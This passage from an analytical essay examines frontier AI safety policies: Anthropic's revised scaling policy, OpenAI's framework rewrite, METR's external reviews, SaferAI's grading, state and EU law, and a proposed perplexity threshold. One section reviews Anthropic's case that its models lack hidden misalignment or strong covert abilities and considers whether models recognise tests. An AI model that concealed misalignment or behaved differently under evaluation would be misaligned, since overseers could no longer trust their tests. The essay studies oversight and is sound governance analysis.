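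He also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have led to enormous costs or a pause, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. Removing that penalty should make it easier to describe the risk accurately.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Many people had understood the policy to mean that the company would stop if the danger became too great, and some critics said people had chosen where to work on that basis. Others argued that a company makes no real commitment if it can rewrite the terms whenever they become inconvenient. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change substantially, and he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what.

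The old text gives each side some support. Since 2023 it had contained an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic later widened to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards, so a careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Anthropic also removed the rule before a model had tested it, rather than invoking the exception.

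Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more positively. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and become more open about its risks. They prefer the third, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

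They still have serious concerns. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report would harm it less than breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. In their view, Anthropic could also have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

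The company's record since February gives mixed support to the argument about honesty. Its August Risk Report did not make clear how close the company was to the threshold for automated AI research, even though the threat of a pause was already gone. In November, however, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed that threshold, an admission that would have had much more serious consequences under the old policy.

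### Clauses about competitors

Both companies' policies take competitors' actions into account, but they place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards by default, and must "rigorously confirm" what a careless rival has done before relaxing them in response.

Anthropic's old exception also started from a high standard and allowed reductions. Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic now begins with a lower set of commitments and promises to do more in certain situations, two of which can require it to delay development and deployment:

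- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It must then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

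If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay in that case.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. The same is true if Anthropic can't tell how careful a rival is. Suppose it has five competitors and is 90 per cent sure that each has contained the risk. If those judgements are independent, it can be only about 59 per cent sure that all five have, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know whether a scenario applies. Under OpenAI's clause, this uncertainty keeps the stricter requirement in place, but under Anthropic's it means that no delay is required.

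Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is also limited, because it applies only while the lead lasts. A company with a six-month lead could delay for roughly six months before the obligation ended. That might be long enough to finish a safeguard already under development, but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

These clauses began to matter in practice in November. Anthropic has now told investors that it has crossed the research threshold, which Version 3.0 defines by the same doubling of AI progress that makes a model "highly capable". If the clauses still apply in that form, Anthropic has to consider whether either situation exists. It could help outsiders check its answer by publishing what it believes about its lead and its competitors' safeguards.

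OpenAI's clause has a different weakness. If several companies adopted it, each could lower its protections to just above those of the least careful developer, as long as it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. That judgement would be the main safeguard against one careless company setting the level for everyone else. OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so others could at least challenge it.

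### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI needs fewer people to approve a change to its framework than Anthropic does. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides, as it does for releases. The board can reverse the decision, but leadership does not need the board's approval first.

In April 2025, OpenAI used this power to remove persuasion from the risks covered by the framework. It reasoned that the harm did not fit its new criteria, and that it could deal with political manipulation through usage rules and investigations. It also prioritised continuous testing of its safeguards over safety drills. AI Lab Watch concluded that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specified little about the level of assurance the company needed.

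On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company wanted the update because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, the announcement in *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by the start of December.

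OpenAI has described many of its new practices in the meantime, including safety cases, monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools, and training without live internet access. These may well be stricter than anything in the old framework, but they are spread across several announcements, and a reader cannot easily tell which are binding, who may grant an exception, or whether the company has quietly dropped one.

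Neither company has to give notice before it changes its policy. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may first see a change when it is already in force. Both could make it harder to amend the policy for convenience and still be able to correct mistakes. For example, they could assess each model under the policy in force when its testing began, so that a new version could lower the requirements only for later models. Emergency exceptions would then need separate approval, preferably from the board.

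## Checking the decision from outside the company

An outsider checking a company's decision about a threshold can ask whether the company followed its procedure, whether its evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the conclusion is right. Each question takes more access to answer than the one before.

| Question | What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | The policy and a dated record of each step | Whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time |
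| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The full assessment, including any parts withheld from the public | Whether a small staff survey can show that a threshold is far off |
| Is the conclusion right? | The models, the raw data and the staff | Whether progress at Anthropic has really doubled |

The public can rarely answer more than the question about procedure. An outsider can answer the other two only if the company grants access. Anthropic gave METR such access several times in 2026, on terms that differed between projects.

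### A review of one document

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. One is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

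Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line separately. Whether the four results together support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If each line alone would lower the chance of hidden misalignment from 50 to 20 per cent, four independent lines would lower it to about 0.4 per cent. But if all four depended on the same assumption, such as that tests would reveal a misaligned model, the chance could stay close to 20 per cent. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

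A careful reader can examine that kind of step from the document alone, and METR's first review of this section worked in much the same way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could assess whether the argument was coherent, but they lacked the data to check the results it was based on.

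Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can find an argument weak and still believe its conclusion for other reasons, so METR's agreement gives little support to the method. Even if the method gave the right answer for today's models, it may fail for a more capable one, and Anthropic will need to make the same judgement again within months.

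Reviews of this kind can still change what a company writes. METR criticised the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its view changed during the exchange.

### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

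METR's two projects on the August report had different terms. The second, which METR published on 5 November, covered automated research and included the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

| | Misalignment, October | Automated research, November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | A private version of the Risk Report, unpublished data and staff interviews |
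| What Anthropic could withhold | Any part of the review, or all of it | Any non-public information |
| What METR disclosed about redactions | There were none | Which important conclusions depended on redacted evidence |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Much of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review but redacted only the November work, probably because METR had far more to reveal in November. It had seen figures on training methods and computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, whereas in October it had seen only a document that Anthropic had written.

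The veto in October matters even though Anthropic did not use it. If a company can block reviews, readers who see only favourable ones cannot tell whether it blocked an unfavourable one. Jurkovic and colleagues reduce this worry for their own review by stating that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes and changed no conclusions. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, which would be surprising if the company routinely suppressed such criticism.

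The November terms deal with the problem better. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore know which conclusions they still have to take on trust.

In a German translation of its assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some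 redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Responding to the assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he says Anthropic withheld details of what is driving the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about.

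Any company could give the commercial reason for redacting almost anything it wanted to hide. The safety reason is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to methods, since a competitor could learn much more from a description of a new training technique than from a figure for how quickly scores had risen. Anthropic could also let a second outside group examine the unredacted evidence. Because the evidence is ambiguous, the same conclusion from two groups working separately would be considerably more convincing than a conclusion from one. Publishing the redacted material after a year or two would let people check how good METR's judgement had been, although it would be too late to help with today's decisions.

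The deeper access produced a more useful answer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but questioned whether the models were still below the threshold. If a reviewer had been asked only whether the risk was low, they would have said yes, and readers would not have learned that the threshold determination was in doubt.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

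METR's reviews also came late, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its report on 14 August. In between, the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider who finds a mistake that late can improve the next decision but not the one under review.

In September, as part of its call to slow the pace of AI development, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Neither of METR's projects shows how well this works. Anthropic engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before *An update on independent evaluators* announced the new arrangements, and they did not have the access it describes. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before the commitment and is separate from it. METR expects different terms for its future work. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside firms, including the one with Apollo Research on covert subversion.

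Outside evaluators who work inside a company could object before a release, when an objection is most useful. To do so, they need to see the evidence while executives are still deciding, and the public will learn of their objection only if the company cannot stop them from publishing it. They may also become less independent over time, because they get to know the staff and may come to depend on the company's goodwill for continued access.

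### Grading the written frameworks

Outsiders with no special access can assess what companies have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so anyone who disputes a grade can find the exact point of disagreement.

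Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The figure of 54 per cent for a company that adopted every leading practice combines the best score on each criterion, whichever company earned it. If two companies each had full marks on a different half of the criteria and nothing on the rest, each would score 50 per cent, but the combined figure would be 100 per cent.

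| Area | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance fairly easily by copying one another. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, though other industries have long had internal auditors. In risk analysis, the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined would score only 39 per cent. SaferAI suggests that the necessary practices may not exist yet, which is consistent with how hard it is to estimate the likelihood of an attack. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

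Much of the vagueness the researchers criticised comes from phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which frameworks attach to major steps, including a pause in development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Several frameworks also became weaker in places when companies revised them. Without a log explaining the changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

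A scoring system like this can reward a company for writing more. SaferAI acknowledges that it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect practice. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk because it describes the role in detail. The score would have been the same if that executive had approved every release without reading the evidence. OpenAI would get no credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because no threshold in its framework required it to.

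The grades are still useful as a measure of accountability. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a detailed commitment, whereas a good decision that no rule required gives them little basis for predicting what the company will do next time. But a high grade does not mean that a company is safe, and a company could hire people to raise its grade without changing any of its decisions. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score with version 3.0 two months after the assessment.

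Graders could test for vagueness more directly by giving several readers a framework and the test results from a past case, asking each what the company was then obliged to do, and measuring how often they agreed. A long framework full of qualifications would not score better for its length. OpenAI's framework would probably do badly on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which the company and its critics read the same table in opposite ways.

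### What the law requires

Some of these promises now have legal force. The EU AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

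New York has passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has adopted an audit requirement. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and wrote the reports on time. Judging whether those tests could have detected a dangerous ability takes different skills and much more access. An audit limited to records would have the weakness Power described.

The EU and Californian rules mainly determine whether a developer must have a framework, what it must cover and who receives it. The developer still writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, sets a higher standard, under which outsiders could verify a threshold and governments enforce it. A court would find it hard to enforce a threshold that depends on words such as "significantly".

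California's $1 million fine is also small for the largest developers, at about a millionth of Anthropic's May valuation. An official public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules could hurt it far more by losing it customers and trust, so the law may work mainly through such findings.

The more precisely a company writes a commitment in its framework, the easier it is for a regulator to prove a breach. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, it makes precision legally risky, even though SaferAI's grading rewards it. Legislators could remove this conflict by setting a minimum level of detail, so that a company could not protect itself by promising less.

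### A separate document for regulators

A company can also respond by keeping two documents: an ambitious voluntary policy and a more cautious text for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker alternative of this kind. Mowshowitz relays his view that Anthropic's compliance framework contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". This would be a serious gap, because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns what models do inside the company, where a model can add to the danger for months before any customer uses it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages risk from internal use, but describing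 current practice does not necessarily commit the developer to continuing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing choices that he thinks show the company's good faith, including its stance on SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot to make them. These choices are evidence about Anthropic's intentions, but they do not make the compliance framework binding on internal use.

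There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document. If every ambitious goal in a voluntary policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would advise removing those goals. A narrower legal text lets the company keep them in the voluntary policy. But the company can weaken that policy whenever it likes, and a regulator may be able to act only on the legal document. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the state might have no case, though that depends on how courts interpret a developer's "own framework".

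A checklist would work well for comparing a company's voluntary safety policy with its legal document. It could list every commitment in the policy and mark whether the legal document contains the same commitment, a weaker one or none. The comparison would take a few hours and require no confidential information, and it would show how much of the policy the company is willing to make legally binding, with fines for violations.

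### OpenAI's proposal for a shared number

Laws and reviews deal with one company's rules at a time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes thresholds that would apply to every developer. It also proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI considers perplexity, used "alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for the thresholds.

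Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln *p* over all tokens) / *N*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which developers try to reduce in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

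In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from pretraining. He describes pretraining as building a better compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. If the program gives each correct token a probability of one half, the text takes one bit per token, and at one quarter it takes two. Pachocki expects surprising new abilities to emerge mainly from progress in compression, so a measure of that progress could give warning of abilities that nobody has yet designed a test for. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his proposal that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached "a certain concrete milestone".

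A shared perplexity limit would settle when the obligation begins. If every developer ran the same code on the same text, nobody would have to argue about how much help is "meaningful", and a company that stopped at the limit could see whether its rivals had stopped too. OpenAI says it now makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says these gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

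The numbers are hard to compare because developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, as Pachocki acknowledges. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a perplexity of exp(2), or about 7.4, while the one that divides it into 150 has a perplexity of about 3.8. Developers could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still have to agree on the text.

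A larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step before answering greatly increases what it can do without reducing its perplexity, as Pachocki himself says. A developer that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining, work on reasoning and tools instead, and produce a much more dangerous model with the same score. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to detect this, and they again raise the problems of saturated tests and uncertain elicitation.

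No one knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss will always remain. Suppose a new model lowers the loss from 1.7 to 1.6. If the minimum is 1.5, the model has removed half of the avoidable loss, but if the minimum is 1.0, it has removed only a seventh. Mint reports that Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, the thresholds would need to be closest together near the minimum, where the gains in loss are small, and no one can say in advance where the minimum is.

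The average also hides a model's ability in particular subjects. A small improvement in virology would hardly change the perplexity of a text collection that is mostly news, fiction and code. A company could use perplexity to decide when to look more closely, but it would still need specialists and a description like CB-2 to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Outsiders cannot yet check the numbers either. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, despite their competitive sensitivity. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, however, TechCrunch reported that the figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Developers who want to stay below a limit also have a reason to choose a text that their models predict badly. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the test text secret and running every model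 on it. It would need access to unreleased models before the later stages of training, which is more than METR had for its October review.

The safeguards would be harder to standardise than the measurement. OpenAI's priority at the first threshold is how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed a score for this. It expects that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". It also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Without an enforcer, a developer that reached the limit first would have to trust its rivals to stop there too.
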